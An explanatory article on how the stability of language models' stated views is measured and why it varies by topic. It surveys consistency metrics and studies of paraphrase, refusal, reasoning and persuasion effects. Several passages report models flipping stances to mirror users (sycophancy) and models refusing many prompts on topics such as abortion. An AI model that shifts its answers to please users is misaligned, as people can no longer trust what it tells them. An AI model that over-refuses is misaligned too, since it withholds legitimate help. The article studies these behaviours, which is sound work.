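# Why language models hold stable views on some topics and not on others

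## What a model's view is and how its stability is measured

In *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (2024), Moore, Deshpande and Yang found that the chat version of Llama 3, a language model from Meta, keeps the same stance across a series of questions about women's rights, but its answers to a similar series about euthanasia vary between support and opposition. The difference could come from the text the model learned from, the later training that turned it into an assistant, or the instructions it receives in use.

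A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes how likely each possible next word or piece of a word is. Its *view* on a topic is the position shown by its answers and actions. The term does not imply inner experience. Some views are factual beliefs, such as that Canberra is the capital of Australia. Others are *stances*, meaning support for, opposition to or neutrality towards a policy, practice or value.

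### How developers make a model and how people use it

Developers build an assistant in stages, and each stage could affect its views. The first and largest is *pretraining*, in which the model predicts each next word in an enormous collection of web pages, books, articles and code. An algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to make the actual next word more likely. Nobody marks which passages are true or which opinions are sound. If the collection holds a thousand essays in favour of assisted dying and eight hundred against, both sets influence the weights.

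Pretraining produces a *base model*, which continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Given "Should euthanasia be legal?", it may continue with an essay, a forum argument or more exam questions. It has still learned a great deal, and its *parametric knowledge* is what it can answer from its weights alone, without consulting a document.

*Post-training* turns the base model into an assistant, usually beginning with *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT). Developers pair example prompts with responses for the model to imitate. For example, a prompt about euthanasia might be paired with a response that sets out both sides and declines to choose. SFT still trains the model to predict the next word, as *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* explains (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025), but on different text.

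The next stage is *preference optimization*. People or another model compare two responses to the same prompt, and training makes the preferred one more likely and the rejected one less likely. The algorithms DPO and SimPO train directly on these pairs. With PPO and GRPO, the model generates its own responses, a reward function scores them, and training reinforces those with high scores. Training on prompts unrelated to politics can still affect political answers, since a habit of caution or agreeableness learned on one kind of prompt may carry over to another.

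After that the weights normally stay fixed, but the *context* changes from one conversation to the next. The context is all the text the model can see while it answers, including the user's messages, any documents, and the model's own earlier replies. It often opens with a *system prompt*, which is a set of instructions that a developer or operator places before the conversation, such as an order to give no opinions on party politics. Every answer depends on both the weights and the context, so two studies of the same model can get different results if only one uses a system prompt. The context can also contradict the model's parametric knowledge, as when a document in the conversation gives Sydney as Australia's capital. Researchers call this a *knowledge conflict*, and they use the same term when a model's parametric knowledge contradicts itself.

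### What "belief" means here

The simplest definition of a model's belief is based only on its answers. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) takes this definition from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel: a model believes a claim if, when asked directly, it consistently states that claim or something compatible with it. This is easy to test, but it leaves out what the model does. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, therefore record both stated beliefs and behaviour. A model may say it supports veganism when asked, but pick the steakhouse when it has a dinner to book and several tools to choose from.

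Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, set a more demanding test. They treat the model's degree of belief in some yes-or-no matter as a hidden number *z* between 0 and 1, estimate *z* from some of the model's outputs, and check whether it predicts the others. For a yes-or-no decision the link is

log-odds of acting = α + β × log-odds of *z*

where the log-odds of a probability *p* are ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), and α and β describe how the model responds to one particular prompt. Suppose *z*, the degree of belief that a patient has kidney disease, is 0.7, with α = 0 and β = 2. The model should then order a test about 84% of the time. If one number per patient reproduces the answers to many differently framed prompts, "belief" is a useful description of the model. If no such number does, the word adds nothing.

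Smolin and Wilder's approach also raises the question of what holds the belief. Candidates include the base model, a persona the model adopts, and a single running instance, meaning the weights plus everything in the context so far. How stable a view is depends on which of these holds it. If a model comes to agree with a user after an hour of argument, the instance has changed its view, but the weights are unchanged, and a new conversation without memory of the old one starts from the original answer.

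Other researchers look for beliefs inside the model, usually with a *probe*, a simple classifier trained to read some property from the model's internal activity. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) lists four criteria for calling what a probe finds a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity across subjects, and use by the model. Most experiments on stability require less. Researchers question the model, intervene, and question it again, and by "belief" they mean a pattern in its answers. They often use the word for stances too, as Geng and colleagues do with moral dilemmas and political statements, so readers can't tell from the word in a title which kind of view an experiment measured.

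The two kinds of view may well behave differently. *Are language models rational?* (2024) describes truth as the standard of correctness for belief, so a false belief is defective. A stance on euthanasia has no such standard. Training text is mostly consistent about the capital of Australia but divided about assisted dying, and a developer who rewards accuracy on the first may well reward restraint on the second. The distinction is not always clear, though. The claim that the death penalty deters murder is empirical, but much of the text that contains it argues for or against the death penalty.

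### Direction, strength and robustness

"The model supports a ban" can describe the direction, strength or robustness of the model's view. *Direction* is the side the model takes. *Strength* is how consistently it takes that side when asked repeatedly, so 95 answers in favour out of 100 show a stronger view than 55. *Robustness* is whether the model keeps its answer despite an opposing argument, document or instruction, or further training against it.

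Two hypothetical models are each asked 100 times whether cities should ban private cars from their centres. Model A supports the ban in all 100 answers, but when a user adds one paragraph about residents who cannot walk far, it opposes the ban in 90 out of 100. Model B supports the ban in only 60 out of 100, but that number stays the same after the user adds the same paragraph and then five more. A survey that only repeated the question would make A's view look more stable, although B's view changes less under argument. A's training may have given it a habit of agreeing with whoever wrote last, which would show only when someone disagreed with it.

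*Consistency* means giving the same answer when the question is reworded, translated or reformatted. None of these changes pushes the model towards a side. *Stability* covers both consistency and robustness, so a claim that a model is "stable" on some topic is hard to use without knowing which one the experiment tested.

For facts, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, propose a way to estimate robustness in advance. They argue that a fact the model holds securely should come with its surroundings, so they also ask about neighbouring facts:

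score = *p* × (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₘ)^(1/*m*)

Here *p* is the share of correct answers to the main question and *p*₁ to *p*ₘ are the shares for its *m* neighbouring questions. If a model names Canberra every time (*p* = 1) but gets two neighbouring questions right 90% and 40% of the time, it scores √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6. The score only predicts robustness, and testing robustness directly requires putting pressure on the model's answers. The score is also hard to apply to stances, because their neighbouring questions have no fixed right answers. For example, a person can oppose euthanasia morally and still want it legal.

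### Divergence between answers

Moore and colleagues measure consistency across four kinds of variation: paraphrases of one question, different questions on one topic, multiple-choice and open-ended formats, and translations. They first convert each answer into support for or opposition to the topic, because saying "yes" to factory farming means opposing animal rights. In the multiple-choice format, they then record the probability the model gives each option. Each answer becomes a distribution, such as 0.7 support and 0.3 oppose, and they measure consistency by how far apart these distributions are.

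The usual building block is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which sums over the possible answers *c*:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ p(c) × ln( p(c) / q(c) )

It is lopsided, since KL(P ‖ Q) and KL(Q ‖ P) generally differ, and it can be infinite. The *Jensen-Shannon divergence* cures both faults by comparing each distribution with their midpoint M = ½(P + Q):

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M)

For a whole set of answers, Moore and colleagues find the centroid, the distribution with the smallest average Jensen-Shannon divergence from all of them. The inconsistency score is that average divergence.

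Now let a model answer one wording with full confidence in support, (1, 0), and another with full confidence in opposition, (0, 1). The centroid is (0.5, 0.5). Between (1, 0) and the centroid the midpoint M is (0.75, 0.25), which gives

KL of the answer from M = ln(1 / 0.75) = 0.288

KL of the centroid from M = 0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.75) + 0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.25) = 0.144

and half their sum is 0.216. The other answer gives the same by symmetry, so the average is 0.216 too. Yet Moore and colleagues put the maximum for two options at about 0.46. The square root of 0.216 is 0.465, so the published scores appear to be square roots of the divergence in natural logarithms, although the printed formula has no root in it. Their maximum of about 0.56 for three options fits the same reading (√0.318 = 0.564). The square root is a standard quantity, the Jensen-Shannon distance, and the documentation of SciPy,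 a Python library for scientific computing, gives 0.4645 for exactly this comparison of (1, 0) with (0.5, 0.5).

On that scale, four invented pairs of answers come out as follows.

| First wording (support / oppose) | Second wording (support / oppose) | Inconsistency |
|---|---|---|
| 100% / 0% | 0% / 100% | 0.46 |
| 70% / 30% | 30% / 70% | 0.14 |
| 90% / 10% | 60% / 40% | 0.13 |
| 50% / 50% | 50% / 50% | 0 |

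Moore and colleagues prefer this measure to the entropy of the model's top answers because it takes confidence into account; entropy would treat the first two rows alike. But the middle rows have nearly the same score, even though the model changes sides in one and never does in the other. In the last row, a model that splits its probability evenly between the two sides on every question gets a perfect score, because its answer distributions are all identical and so match their centroid exactly. Low inconsistency is evidence of a firm view only when the answers also lean clearly to one side.

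### The signed stance score

To recover direction, researchers compute a score from −1 (full opposition to a policy) to 1 (full support). In the version that Ceron and colleagues describe in their 2025 paper, each statement *j* carries an annotation *a*ⱼ, which is +1 if agreeing with the statement means supporting the policy and −1 if it means opposing it. The model's average response *r*ⱼ runs from −1 (always disagrees) to +1 (always agrees). Over *n* statements,

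stance = (1/*n*) × Σ *a*ⱼ × *r*ⱼ

Suppose the policy is a larger welfare state. A model agrees in 90 out of 100 answers that childcare should be free, so *r* = 0.8, and with *a* = +1 the statement contributes 0.8. The model agrees in 20 out of 100 that the state should cut unemployment benefit, so *r* = −0.6, and with *a* = −1 the statement contributes 0.6. The model splits evenly on a third statement, which contributes 0. The stance is (0.8 + 0.6 + 0) / 3 = 0.47, which is moderate support.

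A score near zero is harder to interpret. Suppose one model answers fifty-fifty on each of ten statements, while another supports the policy every time on five of them and opposes it every time on the other five. Both score 0, but only the second takes a consistent position on each statement. The average absolute value of the contributions distinguishes them, because it is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second. Even the second pattern may only reflect a tendency to agree. If half the statements favour the policy and half oppose it, a model that replies "agree" to everything also scores 0. *Beyond Prompt Brittleness* (Ceron, Falk and colleagues, 2024) adds that a score may also be near zero because too few statements on the issue drew reliable answers, and it marks such cases on its charts.

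A model that wavers on a single statement, with a response of *r* = 0, may split evenly between agreeing and disagreeing on every wording, or it may always agree with the first wording and always disagree with the second. The divergence distinguishes these cases because it is 0 when the model splits evenly and 0.46 when its answer flips with the wording.

### The flip rate

Robustness needs a before and an after. The *flip rate* is the share of initial answers that change to the opposing answer after an intervention:

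flip rate = answers that changed sides / all initial answers

The flip rate for model A above, which went from 100 supporting answers to 10, is 90%. If model B draws each answer afresh, its flip rate is 48%, even though the argument had no effect on it. Its answers go from supporting the ban to opposing it with probability 0.6 × 0.4, and from opposing to supporting with probability 0.4 × 0.6, so 48% of them flip by chance. Any weakly held stance will therefore look fragile on this measure, even when the argument has no effect.

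The remedy is a control. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, replay each conversation twice, once with the user's objection and once with that line deleted and everything else identical, and subtract:

effect of the objection = flip rate with it − flip rate without it

Model A's score stays at 90 percentage points and model B's drops to zero. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which studies models that see one another's answers, uses a filter instead. It sets aside every answer that changes when the model merely reconsiders, then counts how many of the remaining answers change towards another model's answer. This filter removes less noise than it seems to, because an answer can stay the same through one reconsideration by chance. If B drew a fresh answer at each step and the other models always gave the opposing answer, about 46% of B's remaining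 answers would still count as conformity. Hao and colleagues set the randomness of the model's sampling to its minimum, which should reduce the problem but may not remove it.

Flips also depend on where the line between the sides falls. Geng and colleagues supplement them with a scale of agreement from 0 to 100, where 50 is neutral, and count movement away from the starting side as positive:

shift = *s* × (after − before), where *s* = −1 if the model began above 50 and +1 if it began below

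A model that goes from 80 to 55 has shifted by 25 points without a flip, and one that goes from 52 to 48 has flipped with a shift of 4. (A model that begins at exactly 50 has no side to leave, and the formula gives it no value.)

None of these figures separates good changes from bad ones. Huang and Zhang can check whether a flip on an arithmetic problem moved the model towards the right answer, but on their moral vignettes they measure only the change itself. A flip rate for euthanasia likewise counts changes prompted by a good argument together with changes prompted by a confident tone.

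## Surveys of model answers across topics

Moore and colleagues found the contrast between women's rights and euthanasia using questions they generated with OpenAI's GPT-4. They asked it for controversial and uncontroversial topics in the United States, China, Germany and Japan, then for about four yes-or-no questions on each topic and about five paraphrases of each question. Including paraphrases and translations, the set had about 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics in four languages. They put these questions to Llama 2, Llama 3, GPT-4o and several other models. For comparison, 84 people in the United States answered related questions on one topic each, and another 81 answered paraphrases.

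The large models were at least as consistent as the people. On the scale from the previous section, where 0 means identical answers and 0.46 is the maximum, people averaged 0.29 across the questions on one topic and the chat version of Llama 3 averaged 0.19. The comparison somewhat favors the models, because people could only answer yes or no, so a slight wavering counted as a complete reversal, while a model's score used its probabilities. Moore and colleagues note that the gap shrinks when they score only the final answers.

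Scores differed widely between topics, which the averages don't show. The chat model scored about 0.4 on euthanasia and 0 on women's rights, while its base model scored about 0.2 and 0.1. Across all the controversial American topics, the chat model's scores ranged from 0 to 0.45, much like people's (0 to 0.44). The base model's scores ranged only from 0.07 to 0.20.

Controversy predicted some of the variation between topics. Llama 3 was more than twice as consistent on uncontroversial topics, such as Thanksgiving and national parks, as on controversial ones, but for GPT-4o the difference was only about 17%. GPT-4 labeled the topics as controversial or uncontroversial, so the labels are rough. Human annotators called 79% of the "controversial" American topics controversial, but also 55% of the "uncontroversial" ones. Moore and colleagues could not say why the chat models varied more by topic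 than the base models. They suspected the fine-tuning data, which the developers had not released.

### What the euthanasia questions asked

The scores of 0.4 and 0 compare answers to different questions on one topic, not rewordings of one question, so they depend on which questions GPT-4 wrote. The four on women's rights cover equal pay, workplace discrimination, reproductive decisions and sexual harassment, and a supporter would say yes to all of them. Three of the five on euthanasia are about whether it is acceptable, whether it should be legal, and whether people have a right to decide how they die. The other two are about whether legal euthanasia could be misused or could lead to involuntary euthanasia, and a "yes" to either counts as opposition.

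A person can want euthanasia legalised and still think that it could be misused. Someone who answered yes to all five questions would score about 0.45, almost the maximum. A model that answers yes to everything would get the same score here, but would score 0 on women's rights.

Moore and colleagues found that models lean towards "yes". When they kept only the questions on which "yes" means support, overall consistency hardly changed, but this is an average over topics, so it doesn't settle whether the lean explains the results for euthanasia. The lean can't explain the whole pattern, because sex education was among the steadiest topics even though its questions include whether it makes teenagers more sexually active, where "yes" suggests opposition. The lean also weakens the comparison between controversial and uncontroversial questions, since "yes" meant support for 94% of the uncontroversial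 American questions and only 65% of the controversial ones.

Paraphrases avoid the problem because every version has the same meaning. Women's rights was again among the four steadiest topics on that measure, which supports the earlier result for that topic. The other three were income inequality, LGBTQ+ rights and transgender rights. The four least steady were abortion, censorship, nuclear energy and terrorism. The result for euthanasia is weaker evidence of an unstable view, because a model with a settled but qualified position would produce it too.

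### Are base models steadier?

Moore and colleagues concluded that base models are generally more consistent than chat models, and that their consistency varies less between topics. But as the previous section explained, a model that splits its probability evenly on every question also gets a perfect consistency score. The paper's appendix shows that the models put most of their probability on the option letters, so the base models were not avoiding the questions. However, the paper's text gives no numbers for how the base models divided that probability between support and opposition.

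The scores fit either reading. In the previous section's invented examples, one model kept its side and the other changed it, yet they scored 0.13 and 0.14, both in the middle of the Llama 3 base model's range. Post-training could produce the chat model's wider range just by making answers more confident, since two lukewarm answers would become identical if they were on the same side and contradictory if they were on opposite sides.

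Base models look less reliable in surveys that record only the chosen answer, not the probabilities behind it. In *Beyond Prompt Brittleness*, Ceron and colleagues tested several base models and got reliable answers from none. In *Whose Side Are You On?*, Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026) compared three base models with their instruction-tuned (post-trained) versions. They asked each model for its stance on politicians' posts, using five multiple-choice wordings, and measured how often the answers agreed.

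| Model (base → tuned) | Agreement, all answers | Agreement without "neutral" and "not sure" | Share of neutral answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.9% → 61.7% | 70.1% → 73.9% | 0% → 11.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 60.8% → 49.5% | 67.8% → 68.2% | 3.1% → 22.1% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 56.5% → 54.2% | 63.0% → 70.3% | 5.1% → 16.2% |

Gemma is much less consistent after tuning, but only when neutral answers are counted. The tuned model sometimes takes a side and sometimes stays neutral on the same question, but it contradicts itself no more often than before. Osman and colleagues do not split these figures by topic, so they do not test whether base models are more even across topics. That claim still rests on probabilities that a model with no view could produce.

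### Firm answers without a firm position

Ceron and colleagues discarded unreliable answers before looking for political leanings. They took 239 statements from the questionnaires that help voters in seven European countries choose a party. For each statement, they wrote three paraphrases, a negation and a version with the opposite meaning. They also reversed the order of the answer labels and drew 30 answers to each prompt. A statement counted as reliable only if the model's stance stayed consistent across all these variations and samples under a given instruction. They repeated the tests with six instructions and averaged the results.

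Larger models passed more of the tests, but even they handled negation badly. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement, is 1 when two sets of answers match, 0 when they match no more often than chance, and negative when they tend to be opposite. Llama 2 70B scored 0.89 between statements and their paraphrases, against 0.90 for six students. It scored only −0.36 between statements and their negations, against −0.69 for the students, because it often gave the same answer to a statement and its negation.

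On the remaining statements, the medium-sized and large models favoured a bigger welfare state, a liberal society and environmental protection. Less predictably, most of them also favoured law and order. A tendency to agree with statements could have produced part of this pattern, since left-wing and centre parties agree with more of the questionnaires' statements than right-wing parties do. Ceron and colleagues therefore looked separately at the statements the models rejected, and the models still matched left-wing parties best.

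The models showed no clear stance on migration, and on foreign policy most models' scores varied with the instruction. Llama 2 13B, Llama 2 70B and GPT-3.5 gave enough reliable answers in every policy area, so a shortage of usable answers does not explain their result on migration. They answered individual statements about migration firmly, but those answers favored different positions. On euthanasia, too, models may give a steady answer to each question but hold no single position that covers them all.

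### Opposed framings and refusals

A harder test is to ask a model to argue for each side in turn. *VAL-Bench* (Gupta, O'Shea and Barez, 2025) uses about 115,000 pairs of prompts built from Wikipedia sections that describe controversies. One prompt in a pair might ask the model to explain why it believes sweatshops harm workers, and the other why it believes they are a necessary part of development. Each prompt pushes the model towards one side, so the benchmark measures robustness more than consistency. A judge model compares the two replies, and the average score runs from 0 (they contradict each other) to 100 (they agree).

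A model could get a perfect score without taking a position on anything, because a pair of prompts scores 100 if the model refuses both, and two neutral replies also count as consistent. If the model refuses only one prompt, the pair scores 50.

The table shows selected results, all for models from 2025 or earlier. The last column is the average over pairs in which the model refused neither prompt, and can be calculated from the other three columns.

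| Model | Score | Refused one prompt | Refused both | Score without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 68.8 | 30.4% | 15.1% | 71 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 68.3 | 8.7% | 2.4% | 69 |
| Qwen3 235B | 42.9 | 2.4% | 0.3% | 43 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 32.6 | 11.7% | 0.5% | 30 |
| GPT-4o | 24.6 | 0.2% | 0.0% | 25 |
| GPT-5 (chat version) | 19.5 | 0.1% | 0.0% | 19 |
| GLM-4.5-Air (base model) | 7.4 | 0.3% | 0.0% | 7 |

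In Gupta and colleagues' figures, most of the gap between the Claude models and GPT-4o comes from the content of their answers, although the paper attributes much of the variation between models to refusals. Without refusals, the Claude models still score nearly three times as high as GPT-4o. Claude Sonnet 4 also declined by replying that it lacked information, which it did on both prompts in 15% of pairs. Even if all of those pairs had received full marks, removing them would leave an average of about 63. GPT-4o usually argued for whichever side the prompt named, while the Claude models more often rejected the premise of one of the two prompts.

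The base model's score of 7 contrasts sharply with Moore and colleagues' finding. A base model only continues text, so when a prompt presupposes a position, the model continues it with a defence of that position. The same model might still give steady answers to neutral yes-or-no questions.

Refusals matter more in comparisons between topics. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) measured how far each assistant's stance moved towards the user's side, using a slope where 0 means no movement. On climate change, Claude never refused and its slope was 0.02. On abortion, it refused 92% of the time, and the slope among its 65 remaining answers was 0.30. When the audit scored every refusal as 5, the abortion slope also fell to 0.02. Claude's stance on abortion is therefore either as steady as its stance on climate change or fifteen times as pliable, depending on how refusals are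 treated. The difference between topics is clear for OpenAI's GPT, which refused only 7% of the abortion prompts. Its slope was 0.79 on abortion and 0.01 on climate change.

Gupta and colleagues also rated each issue by how widely known it is, and models answered more consistently on better-known issues. This held even for the chat version of GPT-5 and for DeepSeek-R1, which almost never refused. A well-known issue need not be divisive, so this result does not necessarily contradict Moore and colleagues' result on controversy, though the two seem opposed. Issues with the top rating include the legal rights of fetuses, which divide people, and segregated schools in nineteenth-century America, which few people now defend.

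### Does longer reasoning help?

A model that reasons before it answers might settle on a more stable opinion. In *Think Again!*, Kour, Nakash and colleagues (2025) tested this with ten models on 20 topics, using at least a dozen questions per topic and repeating each question five times. The models answered directly, after writing out their reasoning, or after reviewing that reasoning and reconsidering.

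Reasoning mostly made the repeated answers less alike. On a scale where 1 means identical answers, Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.99 when answering directly, 0.96 with reasoning and 0.93 with reconsideration, while GPT-4o scored 0.92, 0.90 and 0.89. One explanation from Kour and colleagues is that each run can follow a different line of reasoning to a different answer. Agreement between different questions on one topic changed little for most models. It rose from 0.36 to 0.47 for Llama 3.3 70B after reconsideration, but fell from 0.54 to 0.50 for GPT-4o.

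They also report that models with stronger opinions were less consistent within topics, with a correlation of about 0.9 in magnitude. This is less surprising given their consistency score, which is 1 minus the standard deviation of a model's positions. A model that answers "neutral" to everything gets a perfect score, and only a model that takes sides can get a bad one.

The models in that experiment were prompted to reason. Gupta and colleagues included models trained to reason, and got mixed results. Qwen3 235B rose from 43 to 57 and the smaller Qwen3 30B from 25 to 49, but Claude Sonnet 4 and GLM-4.5-Air barely changed, and DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini scored only about 12. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) reported that DeepSeek models, and mistral-medium-3.5 at medium and high reasoning effort, gave noticeably different answers when asked the same survey question repeatedly.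 Reasoning helps some models, but it does not reliably make their opinions more stable.

### Are the answers artefacts of format?

Some researchers object that a multiple-choice answer reflects the layout of the question more than any view. There is good evidence for this in small models. Du, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Value-Reasoning Reliability in Small Large Language Models*, found that Llama 3 8B favours whichever option comes second. When they swapped the contents of the two options, it chose the same value as before only 33% of the time. Over ten repeats of each item, GLM4-9B, another small model, changed its answer at least once on every item with six options, but never on the unmodified scenarios with two.

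Larger models tend to answer more consistently when a question is presented differently. Moore and colleagues shuffled the answer options and found that the larger models had no preference for a position. Adding an "I don't know" option made no significant difference to consistency. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) reworded the prompt that asked models to vote on parliamentary motions. Smaller models occasionally changed their votes, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini rarely did, and the overall leanings stayed the same. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared answers to an official 62-item questionnaire and a reworded version, and found correlations between 0.79 and 0.97, although an individual model's position on one political axis could still shift substantially.

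Moving from multiple choice to free text makes a bigger difference. Osman and colleagues tested Gemma 3 12B on 2,000 cases, and in 73% of them it gave the same answer to at least four of the five multiple-choice wordings. In those cases, it took the same stance in a direct reply to the politician and in a comment quoting the post only 49% of the time. Two annotators read 90 answers from cases where the formats disagreed and judged that 22 expressed a stance only weakly, ten missed the main point, nine cited a lack of context and five were refusals. The judge model had mislabelled only three. Many of the disagreements were therefore between a clear answer and a hedged one.

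Judge models can also make a model's views look less stable on one topic than on another. In *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026), three judge models classified the stances in the same replies, and they agreed least about the war between Russia and Ukraine (agreement was 0.60 for one type of prompt). In a survey with a single judge, some of that disagreement would appear as instability in the model being surveyed.

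Question format affects models' answers, but it does not explain why the same large model gives more stable answers on women's rights than on abortion when both topics use the same layout and shuffled options.

### Topics that recur across surveys

In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) asked nine models, including GPT-5, about 24 issues. They used three paraphrases of each question, then tried an opposing argument, arguments from both sides, a reversed question and, where relevant, a local language. In 118 of the 216 combinations of model and issue, none of these methods changed the model's initial stance.

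Women's rights is the clearest case of agreement between surveys. Alali and colleagues found that every model gave answers supporting equal rights for women in every paraphrase of the question, and only Mistral-7B, a small model, changed its answer under any of their other methods. Kour and colleagues also found strong and consistent stances on women's rights, even though their score penalises strong opinions that vary. LGBTQ+ rights was also among the steadiest topics under paraphrase in Moore and colleagues' survey.

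Models also hold fairly stable views on the environment. Ceron et al. and Kour et al. both found that models consistently supported environmental protection, and GPT and Claude hardly adjusted their stance on climate change to the user. xAI's Grok did adjust its stance, with a slope of 0.56, not far below its slope of 0.73 on abortion.

Models' answers about abortion are inconsistent on several measures. In Moore and colleagues' survey, they were among the least consistent across paraphrased questions. In the audit of assistants, models either often refused to answer questions about abortion or gave answers that followed the user's views.

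On religion, how stable a model's views appear depends on the answers it can choose from. Kour and colleagues let models answer "neutral" and found that they consistently did. Alali and colleagues asked whether religion should play a role in social life and politics, and five of the nine models switched sides between paraphrases of the question. A model with no strong leaning can answer consistently when "neutral" is an option but switch sides when it has to pick one.

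Models' answers about free speech depend on what the question weighs it against. In the role-play scenarios of *PoliticsBench* (2026), every model supported free speech. When Kour and colleagues set it against social harmony, the models took strong positions on both sides. Few people object to free speech or equal rights as principles, so questions about the principle alone will draw steadier answers than questions about what to give up for it.

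Models' views are more stable on some foreign affairs issues than on others. On Kashmir, eight of the nine models Alali and colleagues tested gave different answers to different paraphrases. On disputes between countries with different languages, the models took opposite stances in the two languages in 37% of cases. GPT-4o-mini, for example, sided with Greece over the Aegean islands in Greek and with Turkey in Turkish. But no prompting method changed any model's initial stance that Palestinians are oppressed or that the 2017 blockade of Qatar was unjustified.

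The issue with the most changes of stance in that survey was whether demands for democracy triggered the Arab Spring. This is a question about causes, on which historians can disagree, so unstable answers are not limited to questions of value.

The strongest recent models now give nearly the same answers however the question is put. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) asked models in four languages how they would vote in Swiss referendums. Excluding refusals, GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four languages on 97.9% of the votes and Claude on 93.8%, compared with 58.3% for Llama and 50.0% for Mistral. Differences between topics show up more when someone argues back. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), at least five of nine models behaved differently in a debate than under direct questioning on 15 of 38 topics, including abortion,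 racial quotas, cannabis and the death penalty. Most often, a model stated a position when asked directly but mirrored the user in the debate.

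## Persuasion and reading experiments

To test how robust a model's view is, researchers record its answer, expose it to an argument or a long text, and ask again.

Geng and colleagues ran their experiment in three stages. In the first, a model stated its position on a question and, in a separate test, did a task in which its choice implied a position. In the immigration task, for example, the model worked at a border checkpoint and had to approve or deny an applicant with missing documents. A denial counted as support for stricter controls. In the second stage, the model did something that filled its context. In the third, it repeated the original questions and tasks.

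The second stage had four kinds of experiment. In the first, two models from different developers debated a question from opposite sides. In the second, one of the models tried to persuade the other with a single technique, such as presenting information or appealing to empathy. In the third, a model read and summarised a political text of up to 80,000 words, and in the fourth, a model researched the same text on the web. The debates and persuasion attempts used 30 moral dilemmas and 30 safety queries, which are requests that one model would fulfil and another would refuse. The reading and research experiments used 51 political questions, on subjects from gun control to student debt.

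The table gives the share of stated positions that changed, then the share of task choices that changed. The persuasion column is for the technique of presenting information.

| Model | Debate | Persuasion | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% / 40.6% | 72.7% / 43.3% | 13.5% / 10.1% | 1.7% / 9.9% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9% / 40.0% | 27.2% / 37.8% | 18.4% / 17.8% | 10.6% / 14.9% |
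| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% / 23.9% | 37.8% / 25.0% | 12.2% / 9.1% | 10.1% / 8.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% / 17.8% | 24.4% / 19.4% | 6.7% / 15.6% | 5.3% / 10.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | 13.0% / 25.6% | 9.5% / 23.6% |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2% / 23.3% | 10.8% / 24.7% |

GPT-5 changed its stated position more than twice as often as Claude 4 Sonnet in the debates, but less often after reading texts. Geng and colleagues conclude that different kinds of context influence the two models. The comparison can't establish this because the debates were about moral dilemmas and safety, while the texts were about politics. GPT-5 may hold its political views more firmly than its moral ones.

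Two features of the debates probably raised the figures. First, the researchers chose questions on which the two models had taken opposite sides, and a model's view is more likely to be weak on such questions. Second, Claude often refused the safety queries, and its refusals tended to convince the other model that the request was harmful. Part of GPT-5's 54.7% may therefore come from GPT-5 starting to refuse requests rather than changing sides on moral dilemmas, but the published figures combine the two.

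The models' stated positions changed early in the conversation and then levelled off, while their choices in tasks kept changing as the conversation grew longer. The persuasion technique affected their stated positions (GPT-5 changed between 61% and 73% of its positions, depending on the technique) but had no detectable effect on their choices in tasks.

### Conservative and progressive texts

Half of the 14 texts leaned conservative, such as Edmund Burke's *Reflections on the Revolution in France* and the policy programme *Mandate for Leadership 2025*. The other half leaned progressive, such as Karl Marx's *Capital* and John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice*. Geng and colleagues give per-text results for four models, and the conservative texts had more effect on all four. On average, Claude 4 Sonnet changed 27% of its answers after a conservative text and 9% after a progressive one. For GPT-5,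 the averages were 15% and 6%. (GPT-5's per-text results average 10.4%, but the main table gives 13.5%. The two figures agree for the other three models.) The models mostly started on the progressive side, so they had more room to move in the conservative direction.

Geng and colleagues also varied how much of a text the models read, from 5,000 to 80,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). With conservative texts, more reading generally changed the models' answers more. With progressive texts, any change came early, and a model whose answers had not changed by then usually did not change later. But the comparison used only four texts, two on each side, which the researchers picked because they had produced visible changes. One of them was Amartya Sen's *Development as Freedom*, after which GPT-5 changed one answer out of 51. With so few texts, the difference could come from how early the political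 argument appears in each text rather than which side it takes.

The appendices list all 51 questions but report results by text rather than by question, so they do not show whether a model's answer on abortion shifted more easily than its answer on gun control.

Geng and colleagues also tested whether the models were responding to passages about the question itself. For each of ten questions, they found the sentences in each text that were closest in meaning. Grok 4 changed 90% of its answers after reading the full conservative texts, and it still changed 90% when the 200 closest sentences were blanked out. When it read only the ten closest sentences, it changed 77%. The researchers conclude that a text's overall framing matters more than its specific information. However, ten sentences can carry little of a book's framing, and they had almost as much effect as the full texts. Testing a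 text on an unrelated subject would have shown how much of the change requires political content.

### Knowledge, medicine and safety

In *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025) used a framework called DuET-PD to compare how models respond to persuasion on knowledge and safety questions. They tested nine models on 650 questions from MMLU-Pro, a set of hard exam questions, and 472 from SALAD-Bench, where the correct option is the safe one. If a model answered correctly, a simulated user insisted on a wrong answer for three turns. If it answered wrongly, the user argued for the right answer. After each turn, the researchers asked the original question again, without adding the model's reply to the conversation.

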